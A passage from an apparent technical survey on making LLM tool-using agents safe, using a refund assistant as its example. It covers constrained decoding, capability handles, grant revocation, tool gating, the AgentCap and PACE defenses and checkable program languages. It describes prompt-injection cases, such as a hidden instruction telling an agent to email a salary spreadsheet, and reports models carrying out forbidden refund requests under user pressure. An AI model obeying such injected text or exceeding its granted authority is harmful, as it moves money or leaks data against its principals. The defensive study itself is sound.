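Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter constraints generally hurt their reasoning more. These findings led to concern that constrained decoding makes models less capable.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) later attributed most of the loss to the prompt in *The Format Tax*. They tested ten models with four formats on maths, science, logic and writing. On the reasoning tasks, merely asking the six open-weight models for a format lowered their scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, while enforcing it in the decoder lowered them by 1.6. Most of the recent closed models lost little or nothing when asked for a format. Letting a model reason first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the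 loss.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) go further in *Constrained Decoding* and argue that the decoder does no harm. They compared constrained and free decoding on eleven open models, keeping the prompt and expected format the same, and constrained decoding consistently did as well or better. They also prove that, given a fixed piece of reasoning, constrained decoding is at least as likely as free decoding to produce a correct answer that the constraint permits. If free decoding produces that answer with probability *p*, constrained decoding produces it with probability *p*/*Z**, where *Z** is the product of the values of *Z* at each step of the answer and is at most 1.

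Part of the disagreement probably comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from badly formatted output and gave credit if it was correct. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it in the required format, which favours a method that guarantees the format. The stricter scoring makes sense for tool calls, because a harness can't run a call it can't parse.

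Both studies give a wrong answer no credit, so their scoring misses the difference that matters most for the refund assistant. A malformed call does nothing, but a well-formed wrong call pays out money. The $75 example fits the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, since masking leaves the probability of the correct choice, handing the case to staff, at 0.1. But free decoding would have produced an invalid call with probability 0.891, and masking turns all of those harmless failures into refunds of the wrong amount.

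*Repair, Not Improvement* also notes that Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling. The likely harm to reasoning is easy to avoid in any case, because an agent can reason in ordinary text and be constrained only when it writes a call. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a decoder that does this by applying the grammar only after the model produces a trigger token.

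### Constraining the types in generated code

Some tools take a program as an argument, such as a script to run in a disposable workspace. A grammar can ensure that the script is syntactically valid, but not that it declares every variable it uses or passes functions values of the right type. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) found that 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code written by open models were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

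Their decoder therefore checks whether an unfinished program can still become a well-typed one. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it only works on finished programs. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number, but `parseInt` requires a string. The decoder searches for operations that turn a number into a string, finds `.toString()`, and lets the model continue that way. It samples a token, checks it, and tries another if it fails, rather than computing a mask over the whole vocabulary. In a test with one small model, the first token sampled passed 99.4% of the time.

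On two sets of short programming problems, this reduced compilation errors by 75.3% and 52.1%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for new code and 5.0% for translated code. Repair of broken code improved by 37%. Generation took 39% longer on one set and 52% longer on the other. Some errors remained because the guarantee covers only programs that the model finishes, and a model steered away from an invalid operation sometimes fell into a loop and ran out of time.

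Types of this kind show little about what a program does. A well-typed script could still refund every order in the database. Languages that track effects in their types can rule this out for whole agent programs.

### Checking past calls during generation

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that uses the current state and earlier calls to constrain generation. One of its rules for a shop assistant allows an order lookup only if the agent has already found the user by email and that user owns the order. A similar rule for refunds would block the 39,988 well-formed calls that concern other customers' orders.

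Agent-C records every call with its arguments, its output and the relevant tool state just before the call ran. It reads that state through small functions supplied by the tool's developers, such as one that checks whether an order belongs to a user. It then translates the rules and this record into logical formulas. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. It does this with Z3, a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together. Agent-C allows the call only if such a continuation exists.

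Agent-C runs this check once the call has all its arguments. Before that, it checks only basic types, such as whether an argument is a number. If a call fails the check and the model is open, Agent-C discards the tokens back to the tool's name and generates from there. Commercial providers don't reveal all of a model's token probabilities, so with a closed model Agent-C must request the whole call again. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error, and the forbidden call never runs.

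Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and the agents never broke a rule. That follows from the method as long as the rules capture the company's policy, so the effect on usefulness is more informative. On the shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% within policy under Agent-C and 76.5% when unrestricted, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B improved from 25.5% to 53.3%. In 17 shop tasks where a user pushed for something forbidden, Claude carried out the harmful request 29% of the time when unrestricted and never under Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

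Agent-C checks only whether some continuation satisfies the rules, which is weaker than a shield's check that the agent can keep them whatever its environment does. Given the $200 limit as a rule, Agent-C would approve a $200 refund while the automatic $50 refund is still to come, just like the simple checker that only adds up the day's refunds. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' state, and the automatic refund violates this assumption. The builder could lower the limit to $150 by hand until the automatic refund has gone through, but Agent-C wouldn't detect that this is necessary.

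### Why the tool still has to check

A constrained decoder controls only what one model writes through one piece of software. The billing system can still receive any call if a script has the billing password, or if someone starts a copy of the assistant with the constraint switched off. Mediation therefore requires a check at the tool boundary, which every call must pass through before it takes effect.

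A check made during generation can also be out of date by the time the tool runs, for example if another copy of the assistant has refunded the same customer in the meantime. A shield prevents this by adding each refund to the total when it approves the call, but the decoder can't do so because the model may still be writing the call.

With closed models, the constraint usually runs on the provider's servers, where the company can't inspect it. If the company relied on the constraint for safety, its trusted base would include the provider's grammar compiler, its masks and the settings of every request. A complete check at the tool blocks forbidden refunds even if all of these fail.

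The results for Agent-C support this division of work. Using the small model Qwen3-8B, Kamath and colleagues compared a version that backtracks through tokens with one that only checks finished calls and asks the model to try again. Neither version broke a rule, because the guarantee came from checking each complete call before it ran. Backtracking, which requires control over decoding, raised the share of shop tasks completed from 36.5% to 42.1% and wasted far fewer tokens.

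## Granting authority as object capabilities

The refund tool accepts any four-digit order number, so the system has to check on every call that the order belongs to the right customer. That check would be unnecessary if the assistant could refer only to that customer's orders, which capabilities make possible. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it in a stated way.

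### A reference that is also a permission

Dennis and Van Horn described capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), when many users' programs were starting to share one computer. In their design, the system keeps a list for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and states what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not write to it. A program refers to an entry by its position, so "3" means the third entry in that program's own list. If the list has five entries, "9" refers to nothing. This suits a language model, which can write any number, because a made-up number with no entry in the list has no effect.

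Unix file descriptors, the small numbers that stand for a program's open files, work in a similar way. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a process can't reach a new object by guessing a descriptor. It must inherit the descriptor or receive it explicitly. But ordinary Unix programs can also open files by name with all their user's rights, which a pure capability system doesn't allow. Duffy (2015) warns in *Objects as Secure Capabilities* that, despite their name, the "capabilities" that Linux and Android inherit from the POSIX standard are closer to ordinary access permissions.

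Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, applies the idea to programming languages. In his language, E, every value is an object, and objects act on each other only by sending messages. A reference to an object is the permission to use it. An object can start out with a reference, create the thing it refers to, or receive the reference from an object that already has it. Agent Communications Vault's notes on *Robust Composition* give the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity." An assessor can therefore follow the references outward from an agent to find everything it could ever reach, whatever text it reads.

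### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. As Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler the right to write files in its own directory so it could record usage statistics, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

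In Hardy's analysis, the compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and it couldn't specify which one it was using. The licence was ambient authority, a right that any code in a session can use merely because the session holds it. Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users could legitimately write there. The staff added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

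With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and each user would pass it a reference to their own output file. A user without a reference to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

An agent that runs with someone's full credentials is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a manager asks an agent logged in to her email and files to summarise a supplier's proposal. The proposal contains a hidden instruction to send the salary spreadsheet to an outside address. The file server accepts the manager's login when the agent opens the spreadsheet, and the mail server accepts it when the agent sends the email. Both access checks work correctly, but the supplier now has a file it had no right to open.

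The agent is also easier to misuse than the compiler, which accepted a file name in one place and did one thing with it. A document can give an agent both the file name and the action to perform on it.

Under the principle of least authority, each component holds only the rights its current task needs. The agent would get one reference for reading the proposal and another for returning a summary. It could not then open the spreadsheet or send email, although the hidden text could still distort the summary.

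### Replacing order numbers with handles

To apply this to the refund assistant, the builder first removes the assistant's ambient authority. The builder moves the billing password out of the assistant's environment and into a small program, the broker, which carries out refunds. The builder also removes tools that look things up by name, such as `find_customer(email)`, because they would let the assistant look up anyone. The identity check now opens the customer's record instead.

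When a customer passes the check, the broker finds their three orders and creates a handle for each one. It stores the handles in a private table for that conversation:

| Handle | Refers to | Permits | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Order 4417 | Refund | Refund assistant |
| r2 | Order 5038 | Refund | Refund assistant |
| r3 | Order 6120 | Refund | Refund assistant |
| v2 | Photo for order 5038 | View | Photo-checking sub-agent |

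The assistant now calls `refund(handle, amount)`, which limits it to the 12 refunds that concern this customer's orders. If the model writes "r4" or an order number, the broker finds no entry and does nothing. The shield's task is also simpler because each handle already identifies one order and one kind of effect.

The broker must look up a handle only in the table for the current conversation. Otherwise, an agent in another conversation could guess "r1" and use it. Long random strings would be hard to guess, but hostile text could cause the model to print one, so the broker should still tie each handle to its conversation.

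Separate handles don't enforce the $200 daily limit, since three refunds of $200 would total $600. In an example from Miller, two objects share a hidden variable that one can only raise and the other can only lower. The three refund handles can likewise share one running total, which the billing system keeps for all copies of the assistant.

Miller's pair also illustrates attenuation, which means making a weaker reference from a stronger one. Whoever holds only the first object can raise the variable but never lower it. A builder could similarly wrap r2 in an object that forwards refunds of $50 and rejects all others, without changing the refund tool.

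Attenuated handles make it safer to delegate work. Suppose the assistant asks a sub-agent to judge whether a photo shows a broken kettle. The sub-agent gets v2, which only lets it view the photo, so text hidden in the photo can't make it issue a refund. The text could still affect the sub-agent's answer, which the assistant will read. The builder can limit this by having the sub-agent return only "broken", "not broken" or "unclear".

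Whoever has a reference has the permission, but a builder can make that permission revocable by giving the agent a reference to a forwarding object with an off switch. After someone turns the switch off, the agent still has its reference, but the object no longer passes anything on. Earlier analyses had supposedly proved that capability systems couldn't enforce revocation. According to Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, those analyses considered only who has access to what and ignored what the objects in between can do. For the refund assistant, the broker can revoke the permission by deleting the table entry.

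### Ending a grant when its purpose ends

Agents often keep a permission after the step that needed it. Santos-Grueiro calls this lingering authority and built the PORTICO monitor to prevent it in coding agents. PORTICO works from a task contract, a file that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant, and what it may never do.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to `api.py` and carry it through to `serialization.py`:

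1. The agent starts with access to `api.py`, its test file and the test command. It tries to read some packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.
2. The agent requests access to `serialization.py`. The contract lists this file as one it may request, so PORTICO grants access. The agent's stated reasons can't authorise anything.
3. PORTICO adds handles for reading and writing the file to the agent's next menu of tools. The agent then invokes them to do the work.
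4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it closes the grant, removes the handles from the menu and rejects any later call that uses them.

Only trusted events, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a person's approval, can close or renew a grant. The agent can't do either by writing that it has finished a subgoal. The contents of `serialization.py` stay in the model's context after the grant closes, because revocation stops further access but can't remove what the model has already read.

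To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that received the same initial rights and grants at the same turns but never withdrew them. Both systems completed the task within scope in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other system permitted all ten. In six scripted cases of writing through an old handle, and in six live-model cases covering file writes, Git changes and network requests, PORTICO permitted none of the actions and the other system permitted all of them.

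These tests confirm that revocation works, but they attempt the reuse deliberately, so they don't measure how often an agent would misuse a lingering right in ordinary work. The three main suites contain only 17, 37 and 14 constructed tasks, each repeated five times with a single model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. PORTICO had no violations on any of them, but its rules and the scoring came from the same contracts. On 14 tasks in real Python repositories, even the agent with full access committed no violations, so that suite can't show a difference in safety.

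The loss in usefulness is clearer. On the 37 tasks, agents succeeded 21% of the time with only their initial rights, 87% when they could request more, and 97% with a fixed list of permitted tools. In 42 further trials on the real repositories, PORTICO completed 31, while the system that didn't revoke access completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early, and some models didn't request access again.

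Because PORTICO relies on its catalog, it would allow a command listed as running tests even if the command also rewrote a settings file. A call might also pass the check just before its grant closes and take effect just after, so a system that runs several calls at once must check the handle again immediately before each call takes effect.

The refund assistant's grant could close when the ticket system marks the case as finished. If no event closed the grant, an assistant working through a queue of emails might still hold the first customer's handles when it reads the second customer's email. The second customer could then use that email to request another refund on the first customer's order.

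### Hiding risky tools

PORTICO both removes old handles from the menu and rejects calls that use them. Santos-Grueiro also tested a version that showed the agent a broad menu but applied the same checks to each call. Like PORTICO, this version carried out no forbidden actions. The broad menu led to more blocked attempts on one group of tasks (84 against 67) but fewer on another (39 against 48), so narrowing the menu had no consistent benefit once a reliable check was in place.

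*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) argues for controlling which tools an agent can see. Its method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), shows a risky tool only if the task needs it next and a trusted step has authorised it. An agent summarising an email never sees the tool for sending email, and an agent replying to one sees that tool only after the system has recorded the recipient as confirmed.

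RACG chooses between possible sequences of tools by giving each a score and taking the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk step counts as 0, a medium-risk step as 1 and a high-risk step as 4. The builder chooses λ. With λ = 2, a high-risk step adds 8 to the score, so RACG selects a low-risk route instead, even if it is up to seven steps longer.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested RACG on simulated tasks with 100 tools, using a program that obeyed every injected instruction whose tool was visible. All the attacks succeeded when every tool was visible, a quarter succeeded when only the next useful tool was visible, and none succeeded under RACG with λ = 2, which still let the program complete every task. Attacks on seven hosted language models succeeded at the same rates, 25% without the risk check and 0% with it. The harness forced models to choose a tool where it could,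 so these results probably depended more on which tools were visible than on the models' judgement.

The guarantee fails if hostile text can set the record that authorises a tool. RACG also can't prevent misuse of a tool after it has been authorised. In the benchmark, reading an email counts as confirming its recipient and makes `send_email` available, but an injected instruction could still change the address. A handle that permits only a reply to the email's sender would prevent this.

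### Checking where a call came from

Handles can't replace every argument, since someone may need to pay a new supplier or write to a new address. Even an agent limited to handles may choose the wrong one because of something it read. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formally defines what it means for a program to be free of such confused deputy attacks, and relates this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted actions. Two recent systems for agents combine capabilities with an information-flow check.

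The first, *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), places a policy engine between the agent and its tools. To make a call, the agent declares a purpose, and the engine checks the request against a written policy. If the request passes, the engine issues a signed token for one action on one resource. A gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance.

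The model writes the declared purpose, so an injected instruction could make it declare "pay bill". AgentCap therefore also tracks where sensitive arguments came from. The engine refuses the token if a payment's recipient appears only in an untrusted document, but the payment can go ahead if the user's request also names that recipient.

An agent may delegate a token to a sub-agent in the same session. The new token must have

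- the same action and resource,
- no more permitted calls and no later expiry,
- fewer remaining delegations.

Each delegation reduces the number remaining, so every chain must end. A token's fixed action is a limitation. A supervisor can't turn a refund token into one for viewing an order, so it must request a viewing token and delegate that.

AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score by 30% after each refused or anomalous call. Three such calls in a row reduce the score from its default of 0.8 to 0.274, at which point the system withdraws all the agent's rights. A hostile email that provokes three refusals could therefore disable the refund assistant, although no money would move.

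Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two prompt-injection benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks only needed the agent to write a misleading answer, which a check on tools can't stop. The others used arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields that it hadn't labelled. Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own task descriptions. In practice, users will ask for things that the policy's author didn't expect, so the loss of usefulness could be larger.

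The other system, *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), turns each authenticated user request into capabilities that limit purpose, resources, arguments, budget and time. Nothing the model writes can create or widen a capability. Before each call, PACE lists the effects the tool's schema declares and checks that a capability covers them all. It also keeps a graph of where data came from and looks for a path from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect.

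On AgentDojo's most successful group of attacks, PACE reduced the success rate from 48% to 0% for Qwen-3.8-27B, from 99.8% to 5.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 100% to 8.1% for gpt-5.6-luna. Usefulness fell by less than three points for each model. PACE was less effective on an enhanced version of InjecAgent, where 30.8% of attacks on gpt-5.6-luna still succeeded. Li and colleagues also searched for new attacks on 30 AgentDojo targets and succeeded on 21 without PACE and none with it, though with so few targets the true success rate with PACE could be as high as 11%.

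Their proofs apply fully only to a certified version, which refuses any call that fails either check. All the experiments used a different version, which can restore a call blocked by the path check if the capability check approves it, and can repair a call and send it without rechecking it. The certified version would probably be much less useful. In a separate test of the components on AgentDojo, each check alone stopped every attack, but the task score fell from 76.8% to 64.6% with the capability check and to 13.6% with the path check.

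### What a correct grant still permits

Capabilities limit what an agent can reach, but the agent can still misuse a right that it properly holds. For example, a customer can talk the refund assistant into an undeserved $100 refund, issued through a valid handle to the customer's own order.

Rights that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can both read customer records and email outsiders can leak the records. AgentCap's policies can forbid an agent from holding both rights, and its analyser looks for such pairs before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the analyser checked all 28 pairs and found six that the policy prohibited. It also found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the policy required a combination of rights for deletion that it also prohibited.

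Someone also has to decide what each task needs. Taking authority from the user's request, as PACE does, suits a personal assistant because the user is entitled to decide. It suits the refund assistant less well because the customer making the request stands to gain from it. The company has to set the limits in advance, perhaps with rules in a policy language such as Cedar that specify when the broker may issue a handle. Tracking capabilities at compile time, as Odersky and colleagues do in TACIT, can check that a program uses only the capabilities it received, but not whether it should have received them.

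If the contract grants too little, the agent can't finish its work, and the company may be tempted to widen it. If it grants too much, the monitor allows actions the task doesn't need. Santos-Grueiro changed the contract for the timeout task and saw both problems. The study didn't measure how long contracts take to write and review, or how often two contract writers would agree on what a task needs, so it's unknown how much work it takes to avoid these problems.

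## Letting the agent write programs in a language that can be checked

Agents increasingly combine many tool calls in one step by writing a short program. Suppose a customer asks which of her last 40 orders arrived late. With ordinary tool calls, the refund assistant would look up each order separately, and every result would go into the model's context. The assistant could instead submit one program that looks up all 40 orders in a loop and returns only the late ones. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* calls this approach strictly more powerful than separate tool calls, because the program can use the same tools repeatedly and process their results.

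A shield at the tool boundary can still refuse any call the program makes, but a refusal halfway through can leave a job half done. Checking the program in advance makes it possible to reject the whole program before it does anything. An advance check can also follow data between calls, which is harder for a shield at the tool boundary. The shield can't easily tell, for example, whether text posted to a website contains an address that the program read earlier.

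### Why no checker works for every program

No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it can refund more than $200. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem applies to semantic properties, which depend on what a program does rather than how its text looks. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

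Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program may refund more than $200. A programmer could then write a program that runs a built-in copy of the checker on its own text. If the checker returns "never refunds more than $200", the program refunds $250. If the checker returns "may refund more than $200", the program stops without refunding anything. Either answer is wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

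A checker can still be useful if it approves only programs it can prove safe, even though it rejects some safe programs. Language designers can reduce these false rejections by leaving out features that make programs hard to analyse.

### Bounded loops, no reflection and no hidden effects

Consider this program, in which `first(4, ...)` returns at most four items from a list:

```
for order in first(4, late_orders):
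    refund(order, 50)
```

The loop runs at most four times and refunds $50 each time, so the program can't refund more than 4 × $50 = $200. In general, a loop with at most *n* passes that refunds at most *m* dollars per pass refunds at most *n* × *m* dollars. The checker can compute this limit without counting the late orders.

The automatic $50 refund is still to come, so the worst case for a customer who has received nothing yet is $250. The shield would therefore reject this program but accept the same one with `first(3, ...)`.

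Now suppose the assistant writes an unbounded loop:

```
while another_late_order():
    refund(next_late_order(), 50)
```

Nothing in this program's text limits how many times the loop runs, so the checker needs a further argument. This is usually an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Suppose the program keeps a running total of its refunds and stops if another $50 refund would bring the total above $150. The invariant is "the total is at most $150". It is true at the start, when the total is zero, and each pass keeps it true because the program adds $50 only if the new total is at most $150. This proves that the program never refunds more than $150, even if the loop never ends. A checker can often confirm an invariant that somebody supplies, but no method can find a suitable one for every program.

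Reflection also makes programs hard to check, because it lets a program look up a function by name while it runs. The program could join two strings to form "refund" and call that tool without the checker finding a refund in the text. Hidden effects cause a similar problem. If a library function called `format_receipt` also issued refunds, counting the visible calls to `refund` would give the wrong total. Every function available to the program must therefore declare its effects, as tools do in the catalog.

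Even a language in which every program terminates can be impossible to analyse fully. Suppose a program reads a whole number *n*, tries every combination of whole numbers up to *n* in a polynomial equation, and refunds $500 if it finds a solution. The program always stops, but whether it could ever refund $500 depends on whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation. If *n* has a fixed maximum, the checker could in principle try every input, but this might take too long. Branches also add to the work, because 40 successive, independent yes-or-no choices produce about a trillion paths.

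### What happened when Linux verified programs

Linux has checked programs in this way since 2014. Its eBPF system loads small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic or monitor other software. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks each program before it runs.

*Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) describes the verifier's method as a form of symbolic execution. The verifier examines every possible path through the program, using descriptions of the values each variable could hold rather than particular values. It is supposed to accept a program only if the program stays within its permitted memory, can't crash, releases every resource it takes, and terminates. Examining every path takes time, so the verifier also limits a program's size and complexity. *Extending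 eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) gives the limit as one million instructions.

The verifier accepts some unsafe programs and rejects some correct ones. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes how it rejected a correct program from the networking software Cilium. The developers had merged two paths to avoid repeating code, and the verifier then wrongly treated a memory address as an ordinary number. Different kernel versions can also have different verifier bugs, so developers sometimes have to rewrite a correct program until every version accepts it.

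False approvals are more dangerous. Jia and colleagues searched the kernel's change records for 2021 and 2022 and found fixes for 22 security-related bugs in the verifier. One let ordinary users read and write arbitrary kernel memory and so gain higher privileges.

Their main argument is that even a perfect verifier wouldn't make eBPF safe. The language is so restricted that programs depend on helper functions, which are ordinary kernel functions that the verifier doesn't check. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and about a third of them could lead to calls to more than 500 other kernel functions. Jia and colleagues found fixes for 18 bugs in helpers over the same two years. They also wrote two programs that passed the verifier and then broke its guarantees:

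- One program passed a helper a data structure with an empty memory address inside it. The verifier doesn't inspect arguments that deeply, so it accepted the program, and the helper crashed the kernel.
- The other used `bpf_loop`, a helper that repeats a function many times. By nesting calls to it, they kept a program running for 800 seconds, and they calculated that more nesting could keep one running for millions of years. Such a program does terminate, but too late for the guarantee to be of any use.

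An agent's tools play the same role as these helpers. A small, checkable language offers little protection if the builder adds an open-ended tool to it. Even with typed tools, a proof about the program is only as reliable as the tools' catalog entries.

Verification may still be useful despite the bug counts, because counts of bugs in the verifier don't measure how many faulty programs it has stopped. The traditional way to extend the kernel is to load a module, which has no such check. Researchers have responded in large part by improving the verifier through automated testing and formal proof, but this doesn't make the helpers safer.

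Other researchers limit the damage when verification fails. *MOAT* (2023) uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate eBPF programs from the rest of the kernel's memory, and adds separate defences because attackers could still exploit helpers. *SafeBPF* (2024) has the program work on a copy of the kernel's data. When the program calls a helper, SafeBPF substitutes the original object, which also prevents some attacks that give a helper the wrong type of object.

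Jia and colleagues propose replacing the verifier with Rust, a programming language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. A trusted compiler would check and sign each program, and a timer in the kernel would stop any that ran too long. Because Rust is more expressive, they expect some helpers to become unnecessary, 16 by a preliminary count. Most helpers would remain, but behind a safer interface. Rex, the subject of the 2025 paper, implements this proposal.

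The eBPF verifier is still part of Linux in 2026, but the kernel's developers no longer rely on it alone to contain hostile programs. Since 2021, Linux has by default prevented unprivileged users from loading eBPF programs. An agent that reads untrusted text is closer to an unprivileged user than to a trusted administrator, because an attacker may influence what the agent writes.

### Termination, analysis and intent in smart contracts

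Smart contracts are programs that control money on a blockchain. Anyone can submit one, and many computers have to run it, so a program that never stopped could block the network. Blockchain designers have dealt with this in several ways:

| Language or system | Main restriction | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Script | No loops | A script's length limits its running time |
| Ethereum | Every instruction uses "gas", which the sender pays for | A program stops when its gas runs out |
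| Clarity | No recursion; loops only over lists with a declared maximum length | Software can calculate a limit on the cost before the program runs |
| Scilla | Pure calculation kept apart from changes to stored data and messages to other contracts | Effects are easier to find and reason about |
| Move | Types that stop code from copying or discarding an asset; loops allowed, with gas | A program can't duplicate or lose an asset by mistake |

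Ethereum's gas limit guarantees that programs terminate, but it doesn't make their effects easier to predict. In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. The fund's contract sent money before reducing the recipient's balance, so the attacker's contract could respond to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed. All of these transactions terminated within their gas limits.

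Clarity doesn't let a contract call back into itself in this way, so it would have prevented that theft. But it can't determine whom a contract should pay.

### How TACIT tracks capabilities

Odersky and colleagues adapt an existing general-purpose language, Scala 3, for agents. Their system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), runs as a server that agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol. The agent submits Scala code, which runs only if it passes the compiler's checks. The agent's own software needs no changes.

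The agent must write in safe mode, an experimental subset of Scala available since Scala 3.8.3. Scala's *Safe Mode* lists six restrictions. They exclude reflection, unchecked type conversions, and annotations that switch off checks, and limit which libraries a program can use. TACIT checks which resources each part of a program can use. It doesn't guarantee termination or limit how many refunds a program issues, because loops and recursion are still allowed.

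It does this with capture checking. As in other object-capability systems, a program can use a resource only through a reference to it. In Scala, each value's type also records which of these references the value can use, called its capture set. A function that writes to the file `out` has `out` in its capture set, even if the write is in a branch that never runs. The compiler may therefore reject a harmless program, but it doesn't have to predict which branches will run.

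A function with an empty capture set is pure, meaning that it calculates a result and has no other effect. TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. When the agent reads a protected file, it gets the text inside a container called `Classified`, which it can't open. It can transform the contents only by passing a pure function to the container's `map` method:

```scala
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)               // accepted
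secret.map(text => { out.write(text); text })      // rejected: uses out
```

The first line returns another `Classified` container. If the agent prints it, the model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user can read the contents through a separate channel. A pure function can't write a good summary, so the agent can also send the container to a second, trusted model, which may run on the user's own computer. The summary also comes back in a `Classified` container.

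Capture checking can also limit how long a permission lasts. When the agent requests access to a folder, it receives a capability that works only inside one block of code. The compiler rejects any program that would carry the capability out of that block, for example by returning a function that reads a file later. PORTICO, by contrast, rejects an expired handle only when the agent tries to use it. TACIT checks some things only when the program runs, such as whether a file path lies inside the permitted folder.

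The trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, the TACIT library, the software that runs the compiled code, and the second model if there is one. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines. Each new domain also needs a layer that presents its tools as Scala functions. This layer took a few hundred lines for each of the two customer-service domains that Odersky and colleagues tested.

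Library code has the same weakness as eBPF's helpers. A programmer can mark a library with `@assumeSafe`, which lets agents call it even though it breaks safe mode's restrictions. The programmer then has to verify that the library is safe. If someone marks a function that runs arbitrary database commands, any agent program that calls it will still compile.

The compiler is also new. Scala's release notes for a test version of 3.8.3 list a change that forbids `@assumeSafe` inside safe mode. Without that rule, an agent could declare its own code safe. Scala's documentation still describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable". Computer-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode needs a further proof.

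### Tests of security and usefulness

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets from a software project containing passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 trials in which the user directly asked for secrets or tried to trick the agent into revealing them. They ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with them as ordinary text.

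| Model | No leak, with `Classified` | No leak, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% |

The design should produce these perfect scores, so the trials mainly test whether the implementation works. Without `Classified`, Claude resisted all 120 injections and leaked secrets in only two of the 11 malicious requests. MiniMax leaked secrets in three injection trials and eight malicious requests. A company that trusts its users but worries about hostile documents would therefore have gained no measurable benefit from `Classified` with Claude in this test, though more attacks, or more determined ones, could give a different result.

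Protecting the secrets didn't reduce how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. Claude completed 99.2% with `Classified` and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues don't treat Claude's improvement as a benefit of the types. Without `Classified`, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Odersky and colleagues then tested whether writing Scala makes agents less capable. On τ²-Bench, three models handled airline and shop customers either with ordinary tool calls or by writing Scala. Scala improved the success rate in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to clearly structured results and compiler error messages. Both would also help without capture checking, so the tests show that agents can work in this language, but not that tracking capabilities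 improves their performance.

MiniMax did slightly worse at coding with TACIT than with ordinary tools, solving 41.7% rather than 43.3% of the 300 real software problems in SWE-bench Lite, a difference of five problems. Odersky and colleagues suggest this is because coding depends more than other tasks on shell habits that are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

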